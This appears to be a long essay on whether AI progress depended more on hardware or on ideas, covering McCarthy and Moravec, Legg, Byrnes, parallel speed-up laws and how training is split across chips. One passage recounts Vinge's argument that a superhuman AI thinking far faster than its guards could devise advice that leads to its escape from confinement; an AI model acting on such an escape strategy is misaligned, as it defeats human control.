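A good reply in defense of the hardware view is that research takes thousands of trials. Suppose a researcher tests each version of a vision program on 100 pictures. At 32,000 seconds per picture, one version would occupy the KL-10 for 37 days, and a thousand versions would take about a century. A machine a million times as fast as the PDP-10 would take 0.16 seconds per picture and finish all thousand versions in less than five hours. Moravec had something close to this in mind in the 1970s, when he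 imagined connecting a million small computers. He later wrote that "the growing computer would be a platform to evolve the algorithms".

McCarthy's challenge therefore refutes Moravec's claim that people in 1976 had a working method that lacked only speed. It does not refute his other claim, because they might still have found such a method much sooner on faster machines. McCarthy allowed for this when he wrote that the shortest path might include more power.

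The challenge also works less well for programs that learn. A vision program with fixed rules can be tested on one picture, but a test of a neural network shows little until the network is well into its training. Reaching that point with a large modern network would have taken trillions of years on a 1 MIPS machine. A researcher without enough computing power has to train a much smaller network, and the results can be misleading. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) re-tested important innovations in language models at small scale. They found that these accounted for less than a tenfold gain in efficiency, out of an estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* also finds that many past improvements to language models helped more when developers used more compute.

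Both findings come from recent language models, so we can't infer from them whether anyone in the 1970s abandoned a good idea after a small trial. But they show that a fair trial sometimes needs a big computer. A slower computer could run the same full-size trial, but only if researchers could wait for the result.

McCarthy's own claim did not pass a comparable test. He believed that a 1 MIPS computer could be intelligent with the right program, but in 2007 nobody could show him that program. This does not prove him wrong, since people may have failed to find it. But his claim has less support than the one he attacked, because the human brain at least shows that a very powerful computer can be intelligent.

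### Whales, elephants and evolution

Animals provide another argument for the ideas view. Whales and elephants have much bigger brains than people, as Moravec himself noted, but nobody has found that they think abstractly the way people do. If processing power were enough, they should. On this view, the difference comes from how a brain is organised, which is the nearest thing in biology to a program.

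Moravec explained the human lead by culture, but McCarthy commented, without arguing the point at length, that modern man is "probably" the most *individually* intelligent animal. If he was right, not all of the human advantage comes from what people learn from one another. Yudkowsky's *New report* (2013), on how fast an AI might improve itself, similarly attributes most of the gap between modern humans and *Australopithecus*, an early relative with a brain about a third the size of ours, to better "software".

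However, size is a crude measure of a brain's power. In most mammals, larger brains have larger and more widely spaced neurons, while primate brains pack them densely. A brain heavier than a human's can therefore have fewer cortical neurons, and Moravec's premise was about the number of neurons. Whales also have no hands or writing, so we would have trouble noticing some kinds of intelligence in them. The animal evidence shows that a large brain is not sufficient for human thought, but it doesn't show whether one is necessary.

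Large AI models weaken the argument somewhat, because developers have given networks new abilities by enlarging them without changing their design much. But those developers already had a design and a training method that worked. A whale's brain might lack something equally basic, in which case making it bigger would not help.

McCarthy also objected to Moravec's use of evolution. He thought it was a fallacy to recommend neural networks to engineers just because animals have them. Evolution can reach only some possible designs, and human designers can reach others. He admitted that he might have misunderstood Moravec. The success of neural networks since then makes his comment look worse than it was. His reasoning was sound, because animals' use of neurons did not prove that machines should use them, and researchers had to build neural networks to find out.

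### The server-farm argument of 2010

By 2010 a few companies owned enormous server farms, and people who expected powerful AI disagreed about whether those companies would build it first. Some of them argued about this on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, in the comments under *What if AI doesn’t quite go FOOM?* (2010). The post, by the user Mass_Driver, considers what might happen if AI does not improve itself explosively.

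Tim Tyler, one of the commenters, expected machine intelligence to begin in the largest server farms. He thought they would have the necessary power five to ten years before desktop computers did, and that their owners would have better access to training data. A user called wedrifid agreed that the first such AI would not run on a phone, but doubted that hardware would decide who built it. This user argued that the theoretical breakthroughs were unlikely to arrive in a form where a mere ten or a hundred times more computing power made the difference.

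As a postgraduate, wedrifid developed factory-scheduling software on a supercomputer, used every available cycle and wished for more. Looking back, wedrifid thought a 286, a personal-computer chip from the 1980s, would have been enough for practically the same paper. Researchers who use all the computing power they have may not need all of it, so their complaints about slow machines are weak evidence that hardware limited AI progress.

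The two moved closer to agreement. Wedrifid accepted that server farms gave an advantage, but thought that funding and like-minded colleagues mattered more. Another user, red75, added that a single company could hide the details of its program but not the scientific ideas behind it.

Tyler was right about where the most capable AI would appear and to mention training data, but some evidence also supports Wedrifid's position. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, after training it for a few days on eight chips. The central idea needed only modest hardware, though turning it into the systems of 2026 took much more hardware.

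A smaller disagreement in the same thread shows how little people knew about which ideas would work. Red75 listed neural networks among the methods that scaled well but could not handle complex situations. Daniel Burfoot argued the opposite, that the listed methods generalised well but scaled badly. Large neural networks now scale and generalise well, but nobody could have settled the question in 2010 without training some.

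### Legg's argument that power helps people find ideas

Tyler quoted Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, to support his case. Legg (2009) conceded in a December blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, that computing power was unlikely to be holding AI back any longer and that the main question was whether people could find the right algorithms. But he argued that computing power would still matter because it makes the algorithms easier to find.

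Legg gave two reasons. A researcher with a faster computer can test more candidate programs, and can also accept less efficient ones. Only the most efficient intelligent programs are useful on a slow computer. Many less efficient ones are also useful on a faster computer, so there are more programs that would succeed for the researcher to find.

The two benefits draw on the same computing power. With ten times the power, a researcher can test ten times as many programs of the old kind, or the same number of programs that each need ten times as much computation, but not both in full. Either is an improvement, and the researcher can choose whichever looks more promising.

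Legg gave a recent example of the first benefit. He had read a paper in which graphics cards trained large deep belief networks (an early kind of many-layered neural network) about 100 times as fast as ordinary processors did. At that speed, a three-month experiment would take about a day.

Legg's post also suggests that McCarthy was right that raw computing power would not guarantee intelligence. Legg mentioned a supercomputer, due in little more than a year, that would perform 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. That is about 20 billion times the speed of a PDP-10, well beyond the billionfold increase McCarthy had named in 1976, and still nobody knew how to make such a machine intelligent.

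Legg discounted computing power too quickly, at least for the kind of AI that arrived. His supercomputer would have needed about 630 years to perform the 4 × 10²⁶ operations that a site with 40,000 Rubin chips can perform in a month. He might reply that a better algorithm would need fewer operations, and the existence of large models doesn't disprove that.

They do fit his argument about search. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence that progress sped up on three of four measures of AI capability. It attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. These models were a new idea, and companies with very large computers were well placed to find it.

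Legg forecast that roughly human-level AI would most probably arrive around 2025, with a 90% chance of it arriving between 2018 and 2036. Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on the post, asked how Legg could be so confident when other experts disagreed. Legg also predicted that sceptics would deny that human-level AI had been achieved. People still argue about whether present AI is roughly human-level, but Legg's forecast came much closer than most.

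### Byrnes and AI on a gaming computer

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, defends a bold version of the ideas view. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has discovered yet and that large language models lack. He guesses that such an AI could match a human in ability and speed on about one gaming graphics card, and that one card would also be enough to train it. Training it would take a thousandth of the compute that companies used to train language models in 2022.

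Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain. He describes it as some 100 million repeating units, each with about six layers, that together run one general learning method. The instructions for building it have to fit in the genome, which is rather small, and human brains changed little after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with the same brain design as those on the African savannah went on to invent farming, computers and rockets. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about what the six layers do, but none has led to a simulation with much practical use. Byrnes concludes that at least one powerful learning method has yet to be discovered.

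Byrnes thinks that language models need so much computing because they learn mainly by imitation. They train on tens of thousands of lifetimes' worth of text, while a person learns from one lifetime of trial, error and planning. Children who grow up without a grammatical language will invent one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did, but Byrnes does not expect a language model to do so if its training text contains no grammar. He also points out that different kinds of network improve at different rates as compute grows, so the computing needs of present models may be a poor guide to those of the next kind.

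Byrnes concedes that such discoveries are rare, but argues that even a valuable method can go unfound for a long time, as wheels on suitcases did. His other example was the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproved despite a million-dollar prize. He added that an elegant proof could still be hard to find. Alpöge, working with Claude, has since proved the hypothesis in 17 million lines, as Williams reported, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct. A shorter proof may exist, but the example no longer supports Byrnes's argument much, especially since a language model contributed to Alpöge's proof.

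A small genome suggests that the brain's learning method is simple to describe, but it doesn't show that the method takes little computation to run. In the 2010 LessWrong thread, red75 argued from the size of the genome that a small group could build a human-like AI, and a user called JoshuaZ replied that a short description can produce an enormous computation. For example, mathematicians can define certain functions in a few lines that no computer could evaluate beyond the first few values.

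Byrnes bases his hardware estimate mostly on his views about what the brain computes, and he calls it a guess. A gaming card may also be slower at this work than its rated speed. It reaches full speed on large, regular blocks of numbers, but the brain sends occasional signals over scattered connections, and imitating this could leave the card idle while it fetches data from memory. A card that runs at human speed would also need decades to gain a lifetime of experience. Byrnes expects engineers to cut this to a couple of weeks by dividing the work among processors. Fitting thirty years into two weeks would take nearly 800 cards, unless the AI learned from much less experience than a person does.

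Progress in language models has changed some of what Byrnes says. In early 2026 he told the interviewer Liron Shapira that he no longer predicted a "plateau" for them, and that their abilities would probably have surprised him if he had been forced to guess earlier. He still thought they struggled where human writing offered little guidance. The proof that Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026 is strong evidence against such a low ceiling in mathematics. It does not meet the standard Byrnes set in 2025, which was an AI that founds a company and grows it to a billion dollars in annual revenue with no human help.

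The success of large models cannot show that a small one is impossible, so it does not refute the central claim. But the claim is still a prediction, and Byrnes estimates that such AI is 5 to 25 years away.

His version of the ideas view also gives little support to McCarthy's. A top gaming card performs a little under 10¹⁴ operations per second, which is close to Moravec's 1998 estimate for the human brain. If an AI with the right ideas needs that much computing power to think at human speed, a PDP-10 running the same program would take about three years to produce one second of thought.

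## Whether many processors can do anything that one cannot

Given enough memory, a slow PDP-10 would eventually produce the same result as a faster machine running the same program. One processor can also reproduce the results of thousands, as McCarthy implied in his remark about parallelism.

### One processor in place of many

Suppose that *p* processors finish a job in *T* steps, each carrying out one instruction per step. A single processor can do the same job by carrying out the first instruction of each processor, then the second instruction of each, and so on. Each round takes *p* steps and there are *T* rounds, so the job takes about *pT* steps. Warnock (1998), in a post to an online group for programmers, credited this argument to Vance Faber, a colleague at Los Alamos National Laboratory.

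The single processor gets the same results because it applies the same instructions to the same data and finishes each round before starting the next. Connecting more processors therefore does not make anything new computable.

The argument also limits the speed-up, as San Diego State University's lecture notes *Speedup* (1996) show. Let *T₁* be the time the best single-processor program needs. Taking turns is one possible single-processor program, and the best one is at least as fast, so *T₁* ≤ *pT*. The speed-up is *T₁*/*T*, so it cannot be more than *p*.

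The speed-up is often much less than the number of processors. Four processors can add eight numbers in three steps, by adding four pairs, then two pairs of the results, then the last pair. One processor needs only seven steps, rather than twelve (four processors times three steps), because it can skip the turns of idle processors. The speed-up is therefore 7/3, or about 2.3. By Brent's theorem, also in the notes, if a job contains *N* operations and takes *T* steps with as many processors as it can use, then *P* processors can finish it in at most *T* + (*N* − *T*)/*P* steps. For the eight numbers, *N* is 7 and *T* is 3, so one processor needs 3 + 4 = 7 steps, and no number of processors can finish in fewer than three.

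A single processor that does the work of *p* processors in turn needs storage for all their data, and sometimes has to do extra copying. In an example from the notes, each of *p* processors reads one number from a list and writes it to the position in the list given by that number. Together they can do this in one step. A single processor would overwrite numbers it had not yet read, so it must first save all but one of the numbers, which takes *p* − 1 steps, and then write them all, which takes another *p*. It still finishes the job, but the speed-up from using *p* processors is 2*p* − 1, almost twice the supposed limit of *p*.

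### Speed-ups larger than the number of processors

Programmers sometimes measure speed-ups far above *p*. Dr. Dobb's, a magazine for programmers, gives two main explanations: the parallel program does less total work, or it uses additional resources besides the extra processors.

The most common extra resource is memory. A processor has a small, fast memory nearby, called a cache, and slows down when its data do not fit there. San Diego State University's notes reproduce a question that Steve Slater, at Berkeley, asked other programmers in 1995. His program solved equations, similar to those for heat flow, in four regions. It took 556 seconds on one machine, 204 seconds on two and 38 seconds on four, so four machines were nearly 15 times as fast as one. Krste Asanovic replied that each machine had only 64 kilobytes of cache, so one region might fit where four did not. Another programmer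 added that the single machine also lost time switching between four tasks.

The same effect would be enormous for a large AI model, such as the one with 10 trillion internal numbers that fills the memory of 35 Rubin chips. If all 35 chips read their shares at the same time, they finish the whole model in about 0.015 seconds. A single chip can hold only a small part of the model and has to fetch the rest from a drive, which takes about 970 seconds at 10 gigabytes per second. The speed-up from 35 chips is then around 65,000, ignoring time lost on the network. If the single chip had 10 terabytes of equally fast memory, it would need only half a second, and the speed-up would be 35 again. The limit of *p* assumes that the single machine has as much fast memory as the many machines have together.

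A parallel search can also gain speed by luck, when one processor happens to start near the target. Research Computing Services' *Limitations of Parallel Speedup* gives the example of a program that looks for one marked cell in a grid. A single processor that starts in the top left corner finds it in the eleventh cell. Two processors with different starting points find it after checking three cells each, and with four processors, one of them finds it immediately. The speed-up is 3.7 with two processors and 11 with four. If the marked cell had been in the top left corner, the extra processors would have saved no time.

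One processor can get the same benefit by checking a cell from each of the four starting points in turn. It then finds the marked cell after at most four checks, so the speed-up is no more than fourfold. The Dr. Dobb's article *Going Superlinear* acknowledges the objection that such results only reveal an inefficient single-processor program, and the objection is correct for this grid.

It also explains most of a much larger speed-up. Köppeler, Pacut and colleagues report in *More Bang for the Buck* that 48 cores (processors that share a chip) looked up items in a list 3,300 times as fast as one. Their program searches a list of 100,000 items from the front and moves each item it finds to the front. This does not help a single core if all items are equally popular. With 48 cores, the program always sends requests for the same item to the same core. Each core's own items collect at the front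 of its list, so its searches become about 1/48 as long. Since 48 cores also search at once, the expected speed-up is 48 × 48, or about 2,300.

Köppeler and colleagues then ran several workers on a single core. The speed still rose in proportion to the number of workers, because the searches still became shorter. Much of the gain therefore came from reorganising the work, which one processor can do too. They add that speed can grow faster than the number of processors only temporarily, because the system eventually reaches a bottleneck.

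### Three meanings of "qualitative"

A cluster's advantage could be qualitative in three senses. An ability is *new in principle* if no single processor could have it, however long it ran. It is *new in practice* if a single processor would produce the result too late to be useful. It is *new in quality* if the thinking itself is better, as a person's thinking is better than a dog's.

One processor with enough storage can imitate many, so in principle a cluster can do nothing that a single machine cannot. The computer scientist Selim Akl disputes this. *Unconventional Wisdom* (Akl, 2018) describes computations that succeed in parallel but not one step at a time. They arise under special conditions, which *Three Unconventional Computational Paradigms* (Akl, 2005) lists as real-time computing, the laws of nature and mathematical constraints. For example, if a machine must read two gauges at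 the same instant, a processor that reads them in turn may find that the second has changed in the meantime.

One processor can do the work of many by handling their tasks in turn, but only if the data stay available until it reaches them. This limit matters for a robot that has to react to a moving world. It matters much less for training on stored text, which stays the same however long the processor takes.

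Andrew Boucher argued in 1997 that parallel computation is fundamentally different from sequential computation, and saw this as a reason to doubt that AI could produce a genuinely intelligent machine. A reply, *In computation, parallel is nothing, physical everything* (2001), calls parallelism irrelevant. It argues that physical processes, possibly including human thought, may compute in ways that no textbook computer can. Even if that is right, it gives clusters no advantage, because a cluster of ordinary processors is still a textbook computer.

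### A training run on three machines

Clusters do have abilities that are new in practice. One example is a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The 1 MIPS processor is again assumed to perform one arithmetic operation per instruction. The modern chip is rated at 10¹⁵ operations per second but achieves 40% of that, because real programs leave it idle some of the time.

| Machine | Useful operations per second | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP |
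|---|---|---|
| One 1 MIPS processor | 10⁶ | about 3 trillion years |
| One modern chip | 4 × 10¹⁴ | about 8,000 years |
| 100,000 modern chips | 4 × 10¹⁹ | about a month |

A single chip would take 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds. A cluster of 100,000 chips would take 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. These figures assume that the cluster loses no extra time to communication and that the single chip has enough memory for the whole job.

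All three machines would end up with the same model, but no chip would last eight thousand years. For anyone alive today, the machine's speed determines whether they get the model at all, so it is reasonable to call the difference qualitative even though the machines differ only in speed.

The boundary is not sharp, however. Ten thousand of these chips would take about ten months, which a patient company might accept. A thousand would take eight years, and the company would probably finish sooner by waiting for better chips. The acceptable wait also depends on the task. A weather forecast for tomorrow is useless if it takes two days to compute, while a mathematician might gladly wait two years for a proof.

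Research also takes many attempts, as Moravec argued. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, granted that a human-level mind might run on weak hardware if people accepted a being that was "literally slow". But he thought it much more likely that writing the software would take many false starts, so he expected human-level AI only after computers had become substantially more powerful than the brain.

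### Problems that outgrow the cluster

Extra speed helps very little when each added step doubles the work. Suppose a safe has a row of on-off switches and opens for only one setting of the whole row. Each extra switch doubles the number of settings. If a machine can try every setting of 40 switches in a day, a machine a thousand times as fast can manage only 50, because doubling ten times multiplies the settings by 1,024. Going from one chip to 100,000 adds 16 switches. Even Colossus 2, which is about 3 × 10¹⁵ times as fast as a VAX, could handle only about 51 more switches in the same time.

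For other problems, the work grows more slowly. The ordinary method for multiplying two square tables of numbers takes about *n*³ operations for tables with *n* rows, so a machine a thousand times faster can handle tables with ten times as many rows in the same time. Whether a cluster makes a difference in practice therefore depends on both its speed and how quickly the work grows with the size of the problem.

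A better method can change how fast the work grows as a problem gets larger. If each switch on the safe clicked when it was in the right position, a safecracker could set the switches one by one. Fifty switches would then need at most 100 trials, compared with about 10¹⁵ for trying every setting. With 200 switches, no cluster would be fast enough to make up for not noticing the clicks.

### Can speed turn into quality?

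The remaining possibility is a better kind of thinking. The usual illustration is a dog's mind running at enormous speed, which goes back at least to Vinge's 1993 essay for a NASA symposium. Vinge argued that people could not safely confine a superhuman AI, because a prisoner who thought a million times as fast as the guards would have years to devise advice that led to escape. He called a mind that was human in everything but speed "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" would involve more than speed, and he showed the difference by asking whether "a thousand years of doggy living" would add up to any human insight.

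He added in brackets that a dog's mind might do better if somebody cleverly rewired it and *then* ran it fast. Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993), a slightly changed version of the essay, keeps the dog example but omits that remark. Without it, the example looks more like an argument against speed than it originally was.

Bostrom (1998), in *FAQ*, adopted the distinction between weak and strong superintelligence. Weak superintelligence is what we would get by running a human-like brain faster. Strong superintelligence would also be qualitatively superior. He took up the dog example too, writing that no amount of speed would turn a dog's brain into the equivalent of a human one, but warned that the distinction might not be clear-cut. His better-known paper from the same year, which forecast when superintelligence would arrive, mentioned only the weak kind until he added a postscript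 in 2005. In it, he suggested that people might first copy a human mind onto a fast computer and then improve its design to make it strongly superintelligent.

The dog example appeals only to intuition, since nobody has run a dog's mind on a computer, but part of it has firmer support. Some programs, like MYCIN, only reach the same answer sooner on a faster machine, while others can use the extra steps to improve their answers. A chess program with one minute per move examines more positions on a faster machine and usually plays better. Extra speed therefore improves answers only if the program can use it, and Vinge and Bostrom both assume that a dog's mind would soon stop improving.

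A year before the FAQ, Bostrom (1997) had described in *Genius dogs* how fast dogs *could* produce works of genius. A person with enough paper, time and patience can carry out any computer program by hand, and he suggested that poodles could learn to do it too. Trainers would teach twenty of them to respond to coloured lights by pushing with a paw, which is enough for the basic operations of a computer. Somebody would then copy the dogs' brains onto an extremely powerful computer and give them a program to carry out, perhaps a simulation of a human genius. Because bored dogs make mistakes, the majority would decide each step, and any dog that disagreed would get a virtual electric shock.

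The joke is sound computing theory. The poodles act as a processor, and they would not understand the result. All of its quality comes from the program, and the poodles' speed only lets the program finish in a useful time. They would never have written the program themselves, but a fast human might. Speed could therefore lead a human-level mind to strong superintelligence without making a dog any more intelligent.

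### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom replaced the two categories with three in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, a *speed* superintelligence does what a person can do, but faster. A *collective* superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and is best at tasks they can divide among themselves. A *quality* superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, though it need not be faster at the work they can do. In 1998 he had refused to count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences, partly because nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

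The guide argues that a sufficiently fast mind can do at least as well as a comparable group, because a group has to divide the task and spend time communicating. Ten people looking for a fact on the internet will find it only a little sooner than one person would, but one person running at ten times the speed will find it in a tenth of the time. A group may benefit from its members' different knowledge and approaches, but a fast mind could try different approaches one after another. This argument parallels the one about processors and has a similar condition, which is that the single mind needs enough memory to hold everything the group knows.

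Bostrom also thought that each form could eventually create the others. A fast mind, for example, could do the research needed to build a better one. But according to Pablo and Leo's summary in *Quality superintelligence*, his definition of quality superintelligence requires a system to be at least as fast as a typical human mind. A brilliant program that took three years to produce one second of thought would not qualify. A cluster could therefore be necessary for quality in Bostrom's sense, even though it would not be the source of that quality.

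### Which hardware advantages come from a cluster

Bostrom's book lists five kinds of hardware advantage that a digital mind would have over a brain. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces the passage. Bostrom was comparing computers with brains, so his list does not separate what one chip provides from what many chips add, but the last column of this table does.

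| Advantage | Brain | Computer | Effect of adding processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of each part | Neurons peak at about 200 signals per second | About 2 billion cycles per second | None |
| Speed of signals | At most 120 metres per second | Up to 300 million metres per second | None, and distances grow |
| Number of parts | Just under 100 billion neurons | No limit set by a skull | Increases directly |
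| Storage | Four or five items in working memory | Far larger and easy to extend | Increases if each brings memory |
| Reliability, lifespan and senses | Tires in hours, decays in decades | Does not tire, and can have millions of sensors | Allows spares and more sensors |

The largest advantage in the table that Bostrom quantifies is the speed of each part, a factor of ten million, and a single processor already has it. He points out that the brain cannot perform many more than a hundred sequential steps per second. It makes up for this by doing a great deal in parallel. In that respect, a brain is more like a cluster of very slow processors than like a VAX. A computer's main advantage over the brain is in serial work, which extra processors do not speed up.

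Signal speed limits how large a single mind can be. Bostrom calculates that if a signal must cross the system and return within 10 milliseconds, a biological brain can be no larger than about a tenth of a cubic metre, while an electronic system could be about the size of a dwarf planet. A data center is tiny by comparison, but its processors exchange data far more often than every 10 milliseconds, so communication delays still matter.

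Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, separates the hardware advantage of more serial power from that of more parallel power and memory. More serial power makes a mind think faster, and even a 10% lead would give it more than an extra month of thinking each year. More parallel power may not make the mind faster, but Sotala suggests that it could act like a larger working memory, letting the mind follow more trains of thought at once and consider more in a decision. He cites studies in which brain size correlates with intelligence among rats, among humans and across species, and infers that more parallel power could make a mind more intelligent in general.

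Sotala's proposal is the best reason to expect better thinking from a cluster, because some decisions depend on considering many facts together. His evidence for it is weaker. A correlation between brain size and intelligence does not show what enlarging a brain without changing its design would do, and whale brains show that size alone is not enough. Experiments with AI models of different sizes are a more direct test.

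Even if larger minds think better, the improvement comes from the size of the program and its memory. A single processor with enough storage could run the same large mind, with the same working memory, by processing each train of thought in turn. It would reach the same decisions, though perhaps thousands of years too late to be useful.

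## How far many processors can work as one machine

A training run that would take one modern chip about 8,000 years would take 100,000 chips about a month if the chips never had to wait for one another. In practice, they wait for earlier steps to finish and for data from elsewhere in the cluster. The more they wait, the less of the cluster's rated speed a single AI can use.

### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

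Amdahl (1967), a computer designer at IBM, argued against people who expected the next great advances to come from connecting many computers. About 40% of the instructions programs carried out were "housekeeping", which put data where the program needed it, and this work seemed to be serial. He thought programmers might halve it but were very unlikely to cut it to a third. The remaining housekeeping would limit a machine to between five and seven times the speed of an ordinary one, even if a separate processor handled it.

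His paper contained no equation, but the one that now bears his name follows in two steps. Suppose that a job takes one unit of time on one processor, and that a share *s* of that time is serial. With *p* processors, the serial part still takes *s*, while the rest shrinks to (1 − *s*)/*p*. The speed-up is the old time divided by the new one:

speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*p*)

If 1% of a job is serial, 1,000 processors run it 1/(0.01 + 0.00099), or about 91, times as fast as one. The first 100 processors give a speed-up of about 50, so the other 900 add only about 41. The speed-up cannot exceed 100, because the serial 1% takes the same time however many processors there are. To get half the rated speed from 100,000 chips, a programmer would have to reduce the serial share to about one part in 100,000.

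Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, answered with results from a 1,024-processor machine at Sandia National Laboratories. Three programs simulated stress in a beam, surface waves and an unstable fluid, and 0.4% to 0.8% of their work could not be split among processors. Amdahl's law predicts speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200 for these programs, but Gustafson reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021.

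He had avoided the law's limit by enlarging the job. People usually use a bigger machine to simulate something in finer detail, so the parallel part grows with the number of processors, while loading the program takes as long as before. If *s′* is the serial share of the time on the *parallel* machine, one processor would need *s′* + (1 − *s′*)*N* units of time for work that *N* processors finish in one unit. With *s′* at 1% and 1,000 processors, the speed-up is about 990. The comparison is partly hypothetical, since nobody would run the enlarged job on one processor.

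The wedding soup takes one cook ten hours of chopping and two of simmering. Extra cooks can make it at most six times as fast, because they can't shorten the simmering. But with a big enough pot, a hundred cooks could make soup for a hundred times as many guests in the same twelve hours. One cook would need 1,002 hours to make that much, so the speed-up is 83.5 times.

AI developers have used larger clusters mainly to train larger models on more text, which is the situation Gustafson's law describes. Producing one answer for a waiting user is a job of fixed size, so Amdahl's limit applies.

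### The Connection Machine

Even when no part of a program is strictly serial, processors can lose time because they need one another's data. Moravec described an example to Hanson, who had asked in 1998 whether AI researchers had used a parallel computer called the Connection Machine before 1990. A handful of AI laboratories did have a CM-2, with 4,096 tiny processors linked in a grid. In 1992, during a sabbatical with the machine's makers, Moravec tried to run a program on it to turn a robot's sensor readings into a map of the robot's surroundings.

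The program used two grids of data and repeatedly had to line them up in new ways, which meant sending data across the machine over slow connections each time. Moravec tried half a dozen arrangements and never got more than about 40 MIPS, or about 10,000 useful instructions per second from each processor. The workstation on his desk ran at 20 MIPS, so two workstations would have matched it with far less expense and trouble.

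Other users had the same experience, he said, and the CM-2s in AI laboratories got very little use. The CM-2 was good at problems in which each point affects only its neighbours. A later model, the CM-5, had a more flexible network, but even the smallest version cost a few million dollars. Moravec sometimes ran learning programs on a few dozen office workstations over the holidays instead. He could not routinely control a robot that way, because his colleagues complained when their computers slowed down.

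*Historical Perspective*, a textbook chapter, uses the heading "Attractive Idea, Many Attempts, No Lasting Successes" for computers that apply one instruction to many pieces of data at once, as the CM-2 did. That verdict no longer holds, because the chips that now train AI models work in much the same way and have succeeded, though with a different kind of program.

Moravec's 1976 essay on raw power addresses the communication problem with a design, based on work by the engineer K. E. Batcher, for a network in which any processor could send a message to any other. All the processors would send at once, and a sorting circuit would order the messages by destination and urgency. The network would then add one blank message for each destination and swap its contents with those of the most urgent real message going there. A second sorting circuit would deliver the filled blanks and return the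 originals to their senders as receipts. A sender whose message was passed over for a more urgent one would get it back and could try again.

With about 1,000 processors, a message would take one or two microseconds (millionths of a second), about as long as one or two instructions on a PDP-10. With a million processors, it would take three to six. The network would need about four sorting chips per processor in the smaller machine and 13 in the larger. This network should have handled the map program well, since lining up two grids mostly requires each processor to send its data to a different place. The CM-2 result is therefore evidence against one kind of connection, and doesn't show what 4,096 processors could have done with a better one.

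Even on this network, local data would have been faster to use. Moravec sketched a version of Lisp in which a processor passes parts of a calculation to other processors that are free. He noted that creating a new list item would usually be faster than reading an old one, because the old one might be in another processor's memory.

### Dividing one neural network among many chips

Neural networks are much easier to divide among processors than Moravec's map program. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) describes the methods developers combine to divide them.

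The simplest way to split training across many processors is to divide the data. Training processes examples in batches and adjusts the network after each one. If a batch contains a thousand documents, a company can put a full copy of the network on each of ten groups of chips and give each group a hundred documents. Each group calculates how its documents would change the network's numbers. The groups then average their results and make the same change to every copy, so all ten stay identical. They need to exchange results only once per batch, but the exchange is large because each copy has to receive nearly two numbers for every number in the network.

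A large network does not fit on one chip, so the company has to divide each copy too. A network consists of layers, and in each layer the computer mostly multiplies the data by a few large tables of numbers, called matrices. Several chips can each hold one block of a table, multiply the data by it, and add their partial results together. The chips have to combine results in every layer, so the method works best over fast connections like those inside a rack.

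The company can also put different layers on different chips, which then work like an assembly line. The chips with the last layers are idle until the first results reach them. If a line of *P* stages handles a batch in *m* portions, each stage is idle for a share (*P* − 1)/(*P* − 1 + *m*) of the time. Four stages are idle for 75% of the time if they receive the whole batch at once, and for 16% if the batch is split into 16 portions. Newer schedules can fill the remaining gaps with calculations that no other stage is waiting for. Many models also contain separate sets of tables, called experts, and send each piece of text through only some of them, so the company can place the experts on different chips.

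Many processors can work on one network because most of its arithmetic is the multiplication of tables of numbers. No entry in the result depends on any other entry, so thousands of units can calculate them at once. Programmers also mostly know in advance which data each chip will need. Larger tables need less communication for the same amount of arithmetic. If the tables have twice as many rows and columns, there are four times as many numbers to move but eight times as many multiplications. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that an H100 chip needs tables with about 900 rows and columns to keep memory from limiting its speed. A bigger network can therefore keep more chips busy, much as finer detail did in Gustafson's simulations.

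Researchers were still learning to do this on a large scale in 2017. On 12 June that year, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote an email to Greg Brockman, Elon Musk and others, which OpenAI (2024) published during a legal dispute with Musk. He wrote that laboratories used to be able to use a large cluster to try many things at once, but not to finish one big experiment sooner, so a university laboratory could compete with Google. He said researchers could now combine hundreds of chips to run an experiment 100 times as large in about the same time. He thought 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly. A month later he mentioned that Facebook had trained an image-recognition network almost 256 times as fast on 256 chips as on one, using a cluster with especially fast connections.

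The 95% figure is Sutskever's impression, and he gave it while asking for more chips. His emails also show that he changed his mind. In February 2016 he told Musk that AI lacked key ideas and that massive clusters were less important. By July 2017 he thought that slow computers might explain all of AI's past failures. He still listed several missing ideas, but he expected researchers to find them once they had enough hardware, which is close to Legg's argument.

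Sutskever's account of the change complicates the view that hardware limited AI progress. Before the change, the total speed of a large cluster was a poor guide to the largest network that anyone could train on it in a reasonable time. Chips and connections improved, but so did the methods for dividing the work, which he credited to many different groups. Laboratories needed new ideas to get the full benefit of hardware they already owned.

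### The critical batch size

Dividing the data among more copies of a network helps only while larger batches are useful. A batch is a sample of the data, and averaging over it gives an estimate of how to change the network. A thousand documents give a much better estimate than ten, but once the estimate is nearly exact, doubling the batch doubles the arithmetic for almost no benefit.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, put this trade-off into a formula. Let *S* be the number of steps (one per batch) needed to reach a given level of performance, and *E* the number of examples processed along the way. Then

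(*S*/*S*ₘᵢₙ − 1) × (*E*/*E*ₘᵢₙ − 1) = 1

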